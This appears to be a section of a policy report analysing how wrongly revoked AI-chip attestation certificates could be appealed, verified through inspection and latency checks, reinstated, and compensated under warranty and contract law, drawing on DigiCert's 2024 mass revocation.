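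The Alegeus case shows how much a day's notice can help a customer that has done nothing wrong. Alegeus could go to court while its certificates still worked and ask the judge to leave things as they were. If DigiCert had revoked first, Alegeus would have had to ask for reinstatement while its websites were down. The case doesn't show a court catching a mistaken revocation, because the revocation was correct under the industry's rules.

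The Malaysian company would find this harder. It may have bought its GPUs from a reseller and have no contract with Nvidia. If the Commerce Department had ordered the revocation, a judge would also have to weigh national security against the company's losses, and would probably want to hear from the government before deciding.

### One exception becomes 83,000

The court order covered fewer than 0.1% of the affected certificates, but DigiCert delayed revoking all of them. It had refused every request for more time until late in the 24-hour period, when discussions with browser makers persuaded it that some customers had exceptional circumstances, such as running critical infrastructure. DigiCert (2024) then invited customers to explain by email why they needed longer.

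DigiCert received about 500 requests to delay revocation. It had no definition of an exceptional circumstance and hadn't recorded the reasons given in the requests it had already refused. By 1 August its staff couldn't keep up, so it postponed the remaining revocations to 3 August, except where customers had finished replacing their certificates. It revoked the last of them that day, five days after its notice instead of one. Rowley later conceded in a report that most of the requests probably weren't exceptional.

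The same could happen with chip revocations. If a badly registered landmark caused Nvidia to revoke GPUs at several hundred companies, they would all appeal in the same week, and the hospitals' cloud provider would be in the same queue as a company with a spare data centre. Somebody would need to decide beforehand which appeals to hear first and what evidence to require. DigiCert went to the other extreme and told its customers that there was "no such thing as exceptional circumstances". Google's Chrome team, which helps enforce the rules, objected that this misrepresented its view that delays should be exceptional rather than routine.

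The rules also discouraged anyone from asking how dangerous the certificates were. When a participant in the discussion asked DigiCert whether it had analysed the risk of the delay, the company called this "a trap question". Mozilla's guidance was that certificate authorities should not justify a delay by saying that a faulty certificate posed no security risk. A company that wants to keep its customers happy is a poor judge of the danger to everyone else, which is a decent reason for the guidance. But the guidance leaves customers with no way to argue that revoking their certificates would do more harm than good.

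### Why certificate authorities saw a threat

The slides call the restraining order an "existential threat" and quote Matt Palmer, who had warned in the discussion that large numbers of customers might start using such orders to avoid security controls. Revocation mostly protects a website's visitors, and no one represented them in the Utah court. If someone had stolen a bank's key, a week's delay granted to the bank could give the thief a week to impersonate it.

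DigiCert also had its own business to worry about. About a month earlier, Chrome had announced that it would stop trusting Entrust, another certificate authority. Many of Entrust's failures involved not revoking certificates on time, according to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), a blog post about the lawsuit. A certificate authority can lose its whole business by revoking too slowly, while revoking too readily mostly annoys its customers. Nvidia could face a similar imbalance if Commerce penalised it for leaving smuggled chips in service but nobody penalised it for revoking chips that had not been smuggled.

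Some of the suggested responses would have harmed innocent customers. One participant argued that DigiCert could have avoided the dispute by revoking the certificates before telling anyone. Palmer thought browser makers might shorten the deadline until no customer could reach a court in time. Tim Callan of Sectigo, a rival certificate authority, wanted DigiCert to ban customers who went to court to obstruct revocations. DigiCert replied that this would punish people for exercising their legal rights.

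This is a danger for any chip appeal procedure that depends on notice. The more often operators used the notice period to obtain court orders, the more tempted the authority would be to give no notice. HDCP's approach seems better, because the manufacturer already has a way to object and the company can go to court itself when it can't wait.

### What the industry changed

The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on their rules, discussed restraining orders in Tokyo in March 2025. Brian Holland, Sectigo's general counsel, suggested requiring certificate authorities to challenge the orders, publishing the names of customers who obtain them and asking courts to penalise misleading applications. He admitted that a challenge would not have helped DigiCert, because it takes at least two days under federal rules (Coclin (2025), *CA/B Forum F2F Plenary final minutes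 Oct 8, 2024*; the date in the title is wrong). A certificate authority must obey even an order that the court should not have granted.

The two relevant rules the Forum adopted that year are instead meant to make revocation less painful, so that fewer customers will want to contest it.

CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025) requires every certificate authority to have a plan for mass revocations and to test it every year. The certificate authorities approved it in July by 29 votes to none, with one abstention. The plan must cover how to tell customers, which was one of DigiCert's main problems. But the rule's text, reproduced in *Mass Revocation Plans*, doesn't require the certificate authority to publish the plan, so customers may not know what to expect. Mozilla had earlier suggested a tougher drill, in which certificate authorities would revoke some working certificates. One certificate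 authority objected in *MRSP 3.0*, a discussion of Mozilla's policy, that its contracts didn't allow it to revoke customers' certificates for practice.

The CA/Browser Forum had already voted in April, in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), to shorten the life of certificates. The maximum will fall in stages to 47 days over about four years, according to Sectigo's *From Tokyo with trust* (2025). Customers will need software that replaces certificates automatically, and the same software should help them when a certificate authority revokes one with little warning. DigiCert blamed the 2024 delay mostly on customers who still replaced certificates by hand, although some with automation had also missed the deadline.

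Neither rule lets a customer contest a revocation. CA/Browser Forum (2025) records a discussion of a different revocation timetable for certificates that violate a certificate authority's own policy documents but not the industry's rules. This would at least distinguish paperwork errors from more serious ones.

In the discussion under Rowley's report, Ryan Dickson of the Chrome team made a suggestion about certificates that is more useful for chips. A customer could prove control of a website in several independent ways when first applying for a certificate. If one of the tests later turned out to be faulty, the certificate could remain valid based on the others. DigiCert liked the idea but didn't commit to it. An authority could do something similar for a GPU by keeping replies from several landmarks along with the results of any inspection. If one landmark turned out to be in the wrong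 city, the authority could check whether the remaining evidence still cleared the chip before revoking anything.

Websites can manage without appeals because a site with the right software can generate a new key and get a new certificate in minutes, so it hardly matters whether revoking the old one was justified. A GPU's operator can't replace the chip's built-in key, so Nvidia would have to accept the old key again to reverse a wrongful revocation.

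Shorter-lived certificates could even leave chip operators worse off. If a GPU's certificate lasted only 47 days, an authority that distrusted the operator could decline to renew it instead of revoking it, as with the renewable operating licences described earlier. A right to object that applied only to revocations, like the one in the HDCP licence, wouldn't help the operator in that case.

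## How would an operator prove its case and get the chips working again?

A wrongly accused operator would have to show that it still has its GPUs and that they are where its export authorisation allows. No single document or test shows both. An invoice shows that the company bought a GPU, and a reply signed with the GPU's key shows that somebody has that key, but the GPU could still be in another country. Since the authority already suspects the operator, evidence from people the operator doesn't control will count for more.

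### Records and serial numbers

Purchase and customs records can show that the operator bought its GPUs lawfully and that they were shipped to the right address, but not where they went afterwards. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as having low effectiveness, because people can forge papers and hide behind obscure company structures. They expect these checks to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

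An honest operator can strengthen its case by pointing to records that other people hold. An American exporter must file a shipment's details electronically before the shipment leaves, and gets a transaction number in return. BIS can look up that filing. The carrier has tracking data, and the receiving warehouse has a log. Gaps in these records usually come from resale, so if the filing names a distributor, the operator also needs a record of every sale since.

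A serial-number inventory is more up to date, and a rack map can show which slot each GPU occupies. But an inventory only records what the operator wrote down, and a matching sticker doesn't prove that the original GPU is there. An inspector would mainly use the inventory to know where to look and which identity each machine should produce when switched on.

### What a live signature proves

An Nvidia attestation request contains a 32-byte random number. The number has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so nobody could prepare the reply in advance. A valid reply therefore shows that somebody used the key after the authority sent the number.

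This works only if the authority chooses the number. A command-line tool from Nvidia can save a GPU's evidence to a file for checking later, so an operator that picked its own number could save the file in March, sell the GPU in April and submit the file in May. Old files are still useful if someone other than the operator chose the number. For example, a customer that challenged the GPU on the night of the alleged diversion would have good evidence that the GPU's key was in use at that moment.

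The signature doesn't show where the key is. A server in Malaysia could forward the authority's number to a GPU in Shenzhen and send back the GPU's genuine signature. The detour would add about 26 milliseconds, which nobody would notice because ordinary attestation doesn't time the reply.

A revoked GPU can still sign, because revocation changes a record on Nvidia's server and does not change the GPU's key. But according to Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, the company's remote service, which is the usual checking service, responds to a revoked certificate with an error code and an empty set of results. An operator using it may therefore have nothing to show the authority. Whoever hears the appeal would need to check the signature separately from the certificate's status.

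### Timing and inspection

Timing the reply provides evidence of location. If a server in Singapore gets a signed answer in 0.8 milliseconds, the device that signed it is at most 80 km away, and nobody could have forwarded the question to Shenzhen. Measurements from other servers often add little precision because they only place the device within larger circles. They mainly protect against one server having a wrong address or a faulty clock. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) cites a method that still works when an adversary controls some of the servers, and suggests checking the result against network providers' records of how traffic travels.

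Strictly, a fast reply shows only that a copy of the device's key is nearby. The device that replies may not even be a GPU. O'Gara and colleagues point out that, with a copied key, another chip could answer from an approved place while the original worked elsewhere. Timing also doesn't show where the device was last month, or whose building it is in now, since the 80 km circle around Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia.

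An inspector can close most of these gaps. The inspector could pick GPUs at random, disconnect the outside network, send each GPU a new random number from a laptop, and have it run a demanding calculation. Disconnecting the network prevents the server from forwarding the number elsewhere, and the calculation would expose a small device that holds the key but has no GPU.

An inspector has to examine a chip physically if its identity has appeared in two places. Both devices hold the same key and can produce equally valid signatures, so no message over the network can show which is the original. The inspector could compare the chip's markings with Nvidia's manufacturing records and look for signs that somebody has opened the package.

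The inspector can examine a random sample instead of every chip. Finding no fakes would be good evidence against large-scale diversion, but poor evidence that any particular chip is genuine. Suppose a company has 1,024 GPUs and has secretly replaced 50 of them with devices using copied keys. All 1,024 would pass a remote signature check, but an inspector who examined 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. If there were only one fake, the chance would fall to about 6%.

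BIS has few staff for inspections. Avellar and Grunewald would let accredited private auditors share the work, but no accreditation system exists yet. Inspectors must also verify the identity of whoever shows them around. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. A video tour is cheaper than a visit, but someone could stage it or generate the footage with AI, so Avellar and Grunewald rate it below an in-person inspection.

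### Putting a certificate on hold

Once the authority accepts the evidence, the next step depends on how it disabled the chips. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the internet standard usually called RFC 5280, lets an issuer revoke a certificate permanently or put it on hold. A permanent revocation stays on the issuer's public certificate revocation list (CRL) until after the certificate's expiry date. The issuer can later change a hold to a permanent revocation or release the certificate. To release it, the issuer publishes an update to the list with the code "removeFromCRL", and the same certificate becomes valid again.

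A disputed chip seems to need suspension, but the CA/Browser Forum banned suspension for public website certificates in 2012, and its *Latest Baseline Requirements* still prohibit it. They also forbid removing any revocation entry before the certificate expires.

In a Mozilla mailing list discussion, *Update Mozilla policy regarding version 1.1.3 of the BRs?*, Wilson (2013) asked what problem the ban solved. Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert, who later wrote the report on its 2024 revocations, gave three reasons for the ban. Most software kept old copies of the lists and ignored the updates that release a certificate, so some browsers would accept a released certificate while others refused it. An entry disappearing from a list was also a warning sign of a compromised certificate authority. Finally, issuing a new certificate was easier than suspending and restoring the old one.

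These reasons are weaker for chips. Because a GPU's key is built in, replacing its certificate may be harder than lifting a hold. Far fewer programs check GPU certificates, and Nvidia supplies the main ones, so it could make them handle holds consistently. Rowley himself said the ban applied only to websites and that there were valid reasons to suspend the certificates of clients, the users or devices that connect to a service. Some issuers offer this. Entrust's *Certificate Revocation and Suspension* provides for suspension when the body that vets certificate applicants requests it.

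The warning about disappearing entries applies to chips. Someone who bribed an Nvidia employee could quietly release a batch of smuggled GPUs. A public log of every release, naming whoever ordered it, would make that harder to hide.

The operator would also lose business during a hold. Man Ho, who worked for the company operating Hongkong Post's certificate authority, said in the same discussion that people may blame an authority for ignoring a dispute if it leaves the certificate active, but the customer may claim for its losses if the authority revokes it. Wilson answered that if browsers treated suspended certificates as revoked, the customer could still claim for lost business.

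Nvidia's software already recognises holds. *GPU Claims*, Nvidia's documentation of its attestation tools' output, lists a warning for certificates revoked with the reason "CERT_HOLD". The newer command-line tool has an option, off by default, to let attestation continue in that case, so each customer can decide whether to trust a GPU under investigation. A hospital would probably refuse it, but a university lab with no secret data might accept it.

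The option may have had little to do with disputes over chips. In an older Nvidia tool, the equivalent setting applied to certificates in the reference files used to check firmware, not to the GPU's own certificate. Nvidia doesn't appear to have published a policy on when it would put a GPU's certificate on hold, or who could ask it to.

### Undoing a permanent revocation

If a GPU fails attestation because of a revoked certificate, Nvidia recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement. This is reasonable if somebody has stolen the key. But a company with 1,024 wrongly revoked GPUs would pay $37–51 million to replace them, based on the $36,000 to $50,000 per chip implied by the smuggling estimate cited earlier. It would also need approval to import more of the chips it was accused of diverting.

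The operator should first ask which certificate the authority revoked. Each GPU presents a chain of five certificates, each vouching for the next, and the check fails if any is revoked. Certificates near the top cover many GPUs, so revoking one by mistake would affect companies that had nothing to do with the case, but a single correction could also clear all the affected GPUs.

If the GPU's own certificate was revoked by mistake, Nvidia could sign a new one for the same key, with a new serial number. Getting its older Python tools to use the new certificate would be harder, because they read the certificate chain from the GPU itself. Nvidia would have to put the new certificate on the GPU, perhaps through a firmware update, or change the tools to look elsewhere. It has published no procedure for either.

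Nvidia could also change its server's response from "revoked" back to "good". This would be quick, but it would break the standard's convention that only certificates placed on hold can be reinstated. Any customer whose software stores permanent revocations would keep rejecting the GPU.

None of these methods is safe if somebody has copied the key. Suppose an inspector confirms that the original GPU never left Malaysia and that a device in China has been using its identity. The operator would win its case, but a new certificate for the old key would work for the device in China too. The original GPU would need a new key, which the operator can't install, so the remedy would probably be a replacement GPU.

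### Waiting for old answers to expire

A change to the central record doesn't reach everyone immediately. Under Cooper's standard, an issuer might update its revocation list hourly, daily or weekly, and software may rely on the old list until the next one is due. For websites, the CA/Browser Forum requires online status replies to stay valid for between eight hours and ten days. In the Nvidia example described earlier, replies are valid for 24 hours.

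A customer in a hurry can request a new status reply and include a random number, which the server returns in its signed answer. Nvidia's output shows whether the two numbers match, and a match rules out an old reply. The operator would have to ask each customer to do this.

The correction may take longer to reach some customers. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that keeps copies of certificate-status data on the customer's premises, including at air-gapped sites, which have no outside connection. Those sites receive the correction only when somebody brings in new data.

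Organisations that relied on the revocation also need to know it was reversed. Many would pick up the change automatically. Intel's service for checking Nvidia GPUs, for example, can use its own local software for the check but still gets the certificate status from Nvidia. Organisations that keep their own lists of suspect chips wouldn't see the change, so the authority should record everyone it told about the revocation and tell them all about the reversal.

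### Licences and blown fuses

Reinstatement would be simpler under the renewable operating licences described earlier, where a chip needs signed permission to keep computing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that could arrive as a firmware update. Each licence identifies one chip, allows it a certain number of clock cycles, and has a higher licence number than any the chip has already used.

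To restore the chip, the regulator signs a new licence and the operator loads it. An old licence won't work, because the chip would reject its number. The chip should be working again within minutes, since customers have no saved status replies that must expire first, and an air-gapped chip can receive its licence as a file.

The outage is worse while it lasts, because a chip without a licence does nothing. Petrie suggests letting chips store several licences to avoid needless interruptions, which would also protect an operator during a dispute. The paper's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for a data-centre GPU, it would last about a week, so four stored licences would give the operator nearly a month to appeal. Smugglers could store licences too, so Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences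 before issuing more.

Some proposed hardware changes would be irreversible. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure that would erase the chip's signing key if anybody tampered with it. Optionally, it would also blow many microscopic fuses and disable the chip for good. An operator who won an appeal would then need a replacement chip. A clumsy repair might destroy a GPU this way, but a bad location reading couldn't, because the design has no remote trigger.

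The same design would have chips install a firmware update regularly, perhaps every three months, or stop working. An authority could presumably stop a chip by withholding the update, but the chip could resume once it had the update.

### An unrecorded move of 1,024 GPUs

Suppose a company is authorised to run GPUs at two sites in Malaysia, one in Kuala Lumpur and one in Johor Bahru, just across the strait from Singapore. Over a weekend it moves 128 servers, each with eight GPUs, from Kuala Lumpur to Johor Bahru without telling the authority that keeps the register. On Monday the GPUs respond to a server in Singapore in 0.8 milliseconds. That is too fast for them to still be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, and the authority wrongly concludes that somebody has diverted them.

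The company may have broken a reporting rule, but it hasn't diverted anything, since both sites are approved. If the authority chooses a hold and everyone works reasonably fast, the dispute might go like this:

| Day | What happens | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nvidia puts all 1,024 certificates on hold, and the authority sends the company the reading and the registered address | Customers with a saved "good" reply accept the GPUs for up to 24 hours more |
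| 1 | The company finds the mistake and sends both site authorisations, the removal firm's delivery note and a new rack map | Customers that refuse held certificates now all refuse the GPUs |
| 2 | The authority sends every GPU a new random number; 1,021 answer, all fast enough to be within 80 km of Singapore | No change |
| 4 | An inspector in Johor Bahru tests 60 GPUs and finds the three silent ones, which broke during the move | No change |
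| 7 | The authority corrects the register, and Nvidia lifts the hold on 1,021 certificates | Customers that request a new status reply accept the GPUs again |
| 8 | The last saved "revoked" replies expire | All connected customers accept the GPUs |
| 14 | A customer with an air-gapped site brings in new status data | The last customer returns |

Most customers would be without the GPUs for about a week, because saved replies delay the start of the outage as well as its end. If those customers all stopped paying, the company would lose about $344,000 at the assumed $2 per GPU-hour. The three broken GPUs can't sign anything, so they would go back to Nvidia for repair or replacement.

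The company spends most of the week waiting for the inspection and the decision. By day 2 the authority knows that 1,021 devices with the right keys are within 80 km of Singapore, and it has documents for an approved site in that area. It could lift the hold then and send the inspector afterwards, which would save the company about $246,000. The remaining doubt is whether somebody copied the keys, and the authority would have to decide how seriously to take that possibility.

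Permanent revocation would make the same mistake much more expensive. Even if the authority accepted the company's evidence on day 7, Nvidia would then have to make 1,021 new certificates and find a way to deliver them. If that took a month, the company would lose about another $1.5 million.

If the GPUs used operating licences as in Petrie's design, each would lose whatever was left of its current licence when it was switched off for the move, so all of them would arrive in Johor Bahru needing new ones. If they had none stored and the authority refused to issue any, they wouldn't start. On day 7 the authority could sign 1,021 licences, and the GPUs could be running that afternoon.

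## Would a warranty or contract claim cover the loss?

Standard sales terms would probably leave the operator with most of the loss. In the example of the unrecorded move, the company got its GPUs back after about a week but lost about $344,000 in rent. Warranties on AI hardware mostly cover repairing or replacing broken machines. A revoked GPU isn't broken in the usual sense, and sellers rarely agree to pay for lost income even when a machine does break.

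### Is a refused chip defective?

American sales law comes mostly from Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted. When a merchant sells goods, Article 2 adds an unwritten promise that they are "merchantable", unless the contract excludes it. The Maine Legislature's *§2-314. Implied warranty* requires merchantable goods to be fit for their ordinary purposes and to "pass without objection in the trade" under their contract description.

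A company with a revoked GPU has a decent argument on both points. Customers who check the certificate will object to the GPU, and Nvidia advertises confidential computing as one of the GPU's uses. The seller would reply that the GPU still trains and runs models at full speed, which is all most buyers want.

Timing is a bigger problem for the company, because the promise covers the goods as delivered. An official comment on Article 2, which the D.C. Council reproduces, gives the seller a possible defence if the loss resulted from "some action or event following his own delivery". If a GPU arrived with a valid certificate and Nvidia revoked the certificate two years later over a bad location reading, the GPU was merchantable when sold. The comment makes no exception for a later event that the seller caused, though a court might be reluctant to let Nvidia benefit from its own mistake.

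A mistake at the factory would give the company a better claim. If Nvidia had matched the GPU's serial number to the wrong certificate before selling it, the fault would have existed at delivery, even if nobody noticed until Nvidia revoked the wrong GPU. But a buyer usually has only four years from delivery to sue, even if it could not have known about the fault.

Damages also depend on the condition of the goods at delivery. Under the New York State Senate's *Buyer's Damages for Breach in Regard to Accepted Goods*, they are usually the difference between what the goods were worth when the buyer accepted them and what they would have been worth as promised. That difference is zero for a GPU that was fine on arrival, but it can exceed the price if the GPU had a hidden fault. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register*, a federal appeals court in 1982 upheld damages of about $202,000 for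 a company that had paid about $46,000 for a computer system. The system never did much of what the seller had promised, and one that did everything promised would have cost far more.

Lost rent would usually count as consequential loss, which is loss that depends on what the buyer uses the goods for. Article 2 lets a buyer recover it if the seller had reason to expect it and the buyer couldn't reasonably have avoided it. A seller that supplies 1,024 data-centre GPUs to a cloud company has good reason to expect the company to rent them out. The company would still have to try to limit its losses, perhaps by renting the revoked GPUs to customers who don't check certificates.

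### What the standard contracts promise

Sellers can replace most of these rules with their own. The New York State Senate's *Contractual Modification or Limitation of Remedy* allows a contract to limit the buyer to repair, replacement or a refund, and to exclude consequential loss unless the exclusion would be unconscionable. Delaware's version, on Justia, presumes that an exclusion is unconscionable when it covers injuries from consumer goods, but not when the loss is commercial.

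Nvidia doesn't appear to publish a standard warranty for data-centre GPUs sold on their own. Its *Product Warranties* lists consumer and workstation cards, developer kits and a small desktop machine. Nvidia tells most buyers to try their distributor or reseller first. The three-year warranty on consumer cards wouldn't help a cloud company, because using the card in a data centre voids it.

The closest public terms are in Nvidia's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023), which cover support for the complete AI servers Nvidia sells under its own name. They can be compared with the terms of two other server makers, Supermicro and Dell. Supermicro, whose co-founder was charged in the smuggling case, publishes its terms of sale on a web page called *Use of This Site*. Dell's American terms, *Commercial Terms of Sale*, date from September 2022.

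| | Nvidia (DGX servers) | Supermicro | Dell (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | As long as the paid support lasts | GPU systems: three years for labour, one for parts | Varies by product |
| Later owners | No cover | No cover | Only if Dell agrees to a transfer |
| Remedy | Repair or replacement, otherwise a refund | Repair, replacement or credit at current value | Repair or replacement, otherwise a refund that shrinks to nothing over five years |
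| Lost revenue | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Most the seller will pay | Price paid to Nvidia | Price of the goods and services | What the customer paid for the product or service in the previous 12 months |

Dell's cap could be lower than the refund Dell promises elsewhere in the same document if a company had paid for its servers in full 13 months before the dispute and had since paid Dell only support fees.

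The GPUs inside a server may not be covered. Supermicro's warranty applies only to products that Supermicro developed and manufactured itself. GIGABYTE's *Enterprise Products Warranty Information* leaves GPUs to the original manufacturer's warranty or the terms of the purchase order. Nvidia refers buyers back to the reseller, so a company could be sent back and forth unless its purchase contract names who is responsible. Resellers don't always make their own coverage clear. ServerOrbit's listing for a single $35,880 GPU, *Supermicro GPU-NVH200NVL Nvidia H200 NVL Tensor Core 141GB*, states a three-year warranty in one place, no manufacturer's warranty in another and a one-year replacement warranty from the shop in a third.

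A company that bought its GPUs second-hand would probably have no warranty from the maker. The *General Warranty* from MiTAC, a server maker, covers only customers who originally bought through an authorised channel, and excludes anything sold by surplus dealers or at auction. Such sales can be legal, so an operator could be innocent of diversion and still have no cover.

The effect of an export violation is less clear. Supermicro and Dell both require customers to obey export law, but neither lists a violation among its warranty exclusions. The seller could still argue that the customer broke the contract first, and a customer accused of diversion would have to disprove the accusation before its own claim could succeed. Both companies do refuse cover if someone has removed or altered the original identification marks. If a technician relabels a server after a repair, the company could therefore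 lose its warranty cover, and an inspector could become suspicious.

Even the three GPUs that actually broke in the unrecorded move might not be covered. Nvidia's *References and Guidelines*, a guide to its enterprise support, excludes damage from moving equipment and tells customers to confirm that support is available at the new site. At ServerOrbit's price, three replacements would cost $107,640.

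### When repair or replacement can't help

The company's best argument against these limits is that repair or replacement can't solve its problem. Under Article 2, a buyer whose only permitted remedy "fails of its essential purpose" can use the law's ordinary remedies instead. Typically, the seller keeps trying to repair a machine that never works. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text* explains that a sales contract must leave the buyer with at least "minimum adequate remedies".

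A revoked GPU could fit this rule, because Nvidia could replace it with an identical one, register the new GPU to the same distrusted customer and revoke that one too. But a remedy for defects can't fail if the law doesn't consider the GPU defective, so the customer would first have to win the argument about delivery. Nvidia's terms also promise a refund if repair and replacement don't work, and a seller willing to refund the price can usually argue that its remedy hasn't failed.

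Winning on this point might still not recover the lost rent. American courts disagree about whether an exclusion of consequential loss survives when the repair remedy fails. In an earlier *Chatlos* appeal, in 1980, the court held that the seller's repair remedy had failed but still enforced the exclusion. Nvidia, Supermicro and Dell all state in their terms that the exclusion applies even if the remedy fails, so a company that signed them would have a hard time persuading a judge that it had agreed to something else.

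### Nvidia's mistake or the government's order

If Nvidia revoked the GPUs by mistake, for example by mistyping a serial number, its DGX terms would exclude liability for lost revenue even if it was negligent. Nvidia doesn't promise in those terms that a certificate will stay valid, or that it will correct a mistaken revocation. Customers with the better support plans can expect a response within an hour when a problem has halted their business, but not necessarily a fix. Supermicro or Dell would have an easier defence, since neither made the mistake.

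If the Commerce Department ordered the revocation, the seller could also rely on a force majeure clause, which excuses a party that fails to perform because of events outside its control. Supermicro's clause covers any "order, regulation, request" of a government authority, so an informal phone call might be enough. Dell's covers "governmental or regulatory actions". Nvidia's more general clause excuses delays or failures for reasons beyond the company's reasonable control.

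Article 2 similarly excuses a seller that fails to deliver because it obeyed a government order in good faith, even if the order later proves invalid. The GPUs in this example have already been delivered, so the rule would matter mainly for replacements. A seller that owed the company new GPUs could refuse to ship them while the government was blocking exports to the company.

The two situations can overlap. If Commerce ordered Nvidia to revoke 50 GPUs and Nvidia revoked all 1,024, the order would not cover the other 974. The company that owned the GPUs could make that argument only if it had seen the order. Any claim for compensation from the government would fall under public law, not contract.

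### Sellers who switched off their customers' equipment

The company could instead argue that nobody had the right to interfere with its GPUs, whether or not they were defective. Sellers and lenders have remotely disabled customers' computers and cars for decades, and courts have sometimes made them pay for it.

Under Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a lender whose loan is secured by equipment may make that equipment unusable after the borrower defaults, without a court order, as long as it doesn't breach the peace. Supermicro's terms of sale give it a security interest in its servers until the buyer has paid, so it might have this right against a customer that stopped paying. The right doesn't apply to a company that has paid in full and has no loan secured by its GPUs.

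A contract can also permit a supplier to disable a product. In *American Computer Trust Leasing v. Jack Farrell Implement*, a software company remotely turned off the software of several farm-equipment dealers after they stopped paying for their computer systems. The federal courts rejected the dealers' complaint in 1991 and 1992 because the company had a contractual right to cut off customers in default.

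The sellers who lost had no such right. In *Werner, Zaroff v. Lewis*, a 1992 New York case, a programmer hid an instruction in a law firm's billing software that made the software stop working at a certain claim number, apparently so that the firm would have to hire him again. The court awarded punitive damages. In *In re Hampton* (2005), a car dealer fitted a device that stopped the car from starting unless the buyer regularly entered a code. The buyer went bankrupt, which legally barred most attempts to collect her debts. The bankruptcy court held that the dealer violated that bar by leaving her without the codes she needed.

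*Hampton* is a useful precedent for the renewable operating licences described earlier, because the dealer disabled the car by failing to supply something. An authority that refused to sign a new licence for a GPU might likewise be unable to argue that it took no action.

Lenders also disable things by mistake. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, sued the car-loan company USASF Servicing, alleging it had wrongly disabled borrowers' cars thousands of times. Each borrower probably lost much less than a lawyer would have charged, which may be why it took a regulator to bring the case.

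These cases suggest that an operator should read its contract's revocation terms closely. A mistaken revocation might not breach a contract that allowed Nvidia to revoke a certificate on reasonable suspicion of diversion, but it would breach one that required actual diversion. Nvidia could also argue that it never touched the company's GPUs, since revocation only changes a record on Nvidia's own server. That argument weakens the company's case, though it is less convincing if Nvidia designed its products so that other people's software would act on the record.

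English law gives the buyer a somewhat better starting point. Under the Sale of Goods Act 1979, the seller implicitly promises that the buyer will enjoy "quiet possession" of the goods. Unlike the American promise of merchantability, this promise can be broken after delivery. In *Rubicon Computer Systems v United Paints* (2000), a supplier in a dispute with its customer installed a time lock that shut the customer out of its computer system. The Court of Appeal held that this broke the promise of quiet possession.

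English law doesn't let a seller exclude this promise in domestic sales, but many international sales are exempt, so a Malaysian company couldn't count on that protection. Malaysia's Sale of Goods Act contains a similar promise but lets the parties agree to exclude it. If the company bought from a reseller, its claim would be against the reseller, which could answer that it isn't responsible for somebody else's wrongful interference. That defence would be stronger if Nvidia had acted wrongfully than if Nvidia had a lawful right to interfere.

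### A month without 1,024 GPUs

If all 1,024 GPUs were out of use for 30 days, the company would lose 737,280 GPU-hours. If every GPU would otherwise have been rented, that time would be worth $1,474,560 at the $2 an hour assumed throughout, or $1,843,200 at $2.50. The company would save perhaps $74,000 on electricity, assuming each GPU would have used a kilowatt at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, but it would still owe rent, salaries and loan payments.

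| Remedy | Value for 1,024 GPUs | What the company would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full refund at $35,880 each | $36,741,120 | The GPUs, and the month's rent |
| Refund after two years, on Dell's formula | $22,044,672 | The same, and possibly enough money to buy new GPUs |
| Replacement GPUs after ten days | No cash | $491,520 in rent for the ten days |
| A service credit of 10% of the month's rent | $147,456 | About $1.3 million |
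| $25 per device, as in the HDCP licence | $25,600 | About $1.4 million |

The service credit is hypothetical, but cloud companies often promise their customers similar credits for outages. The company might therefore have to pay credits to its customers while receiving none from Nvidia.

A refund could be one of the worse outcomes for the company, because it would have to return its GPUs and then find a seller willing to supply a buyer recently accused of smuggling. A company that expects to win its appeal would usually rather keep the GPUs and receive a month's rent, which costs the seller about 4% as much as a refund.

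On these figures, the exclusion of lost revenue is a bigger obstacle than the liability cap. The price of the GPUs equals almost 25 months of full rent, so the company could recover the whole month's loss under Nvidia's or Supermicro's cap if the contract allowed claims for lost revenue. An operator with limited bargaining power should probably try to change that exclusion rather than the cap.

### What a better contract could promise

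Sellers have good reasons to refuse open-ended liability. Nvidia can't know whether a GPU will run a university experiment or a hospital's booking system, while the operator can plan for its own customers' needs. Nvidia states in its DGX terms that it set its prices in reliance on the liability limits, so removing them would presumably raise prices for everyone. A mistake could also affect many customers at once. If a badly registered landmark led Nvidia to revoke 100,000 GPUs for 30 days, the lost rent at $2 an hour per GPU would be $144 million. A maker facing such bills might hesitate to revoke chips that really had been smuggled.

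A fixed daily payment would deal with much of this. Nvidia could agree to pay $48 a day, the rent assumed here, for each GPU it wrongly revoked, for up to 60 days. It would owe at most $2,880 per GPU, or about 8% of ServerOrbit's price, and nobody would have to argue about the operator's lost profits. The contract would need to define a wrongful revocation by the result of an appeal, because otherwise the operator would have to prove its innocence again to get the money. It should also state whether the payment applies when the government ordered the revocation.

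Replacement capacity might be worth more to the customers. Nvidia or a large cloud company could promise to lend an operator GPUs in another data centre while it appealed. Keeping 1,024 spare GPUs idle would tie up about $37 million, so the lender would need to rent them out to customers who agreed to give them up at short notice. Lending GPUs would also be safer than letting the operator keep using the disputed ones, since the lender would control the hardware. Some of the operator's customers couldn't move, though, because of the size of their data or laws about where they may store it.

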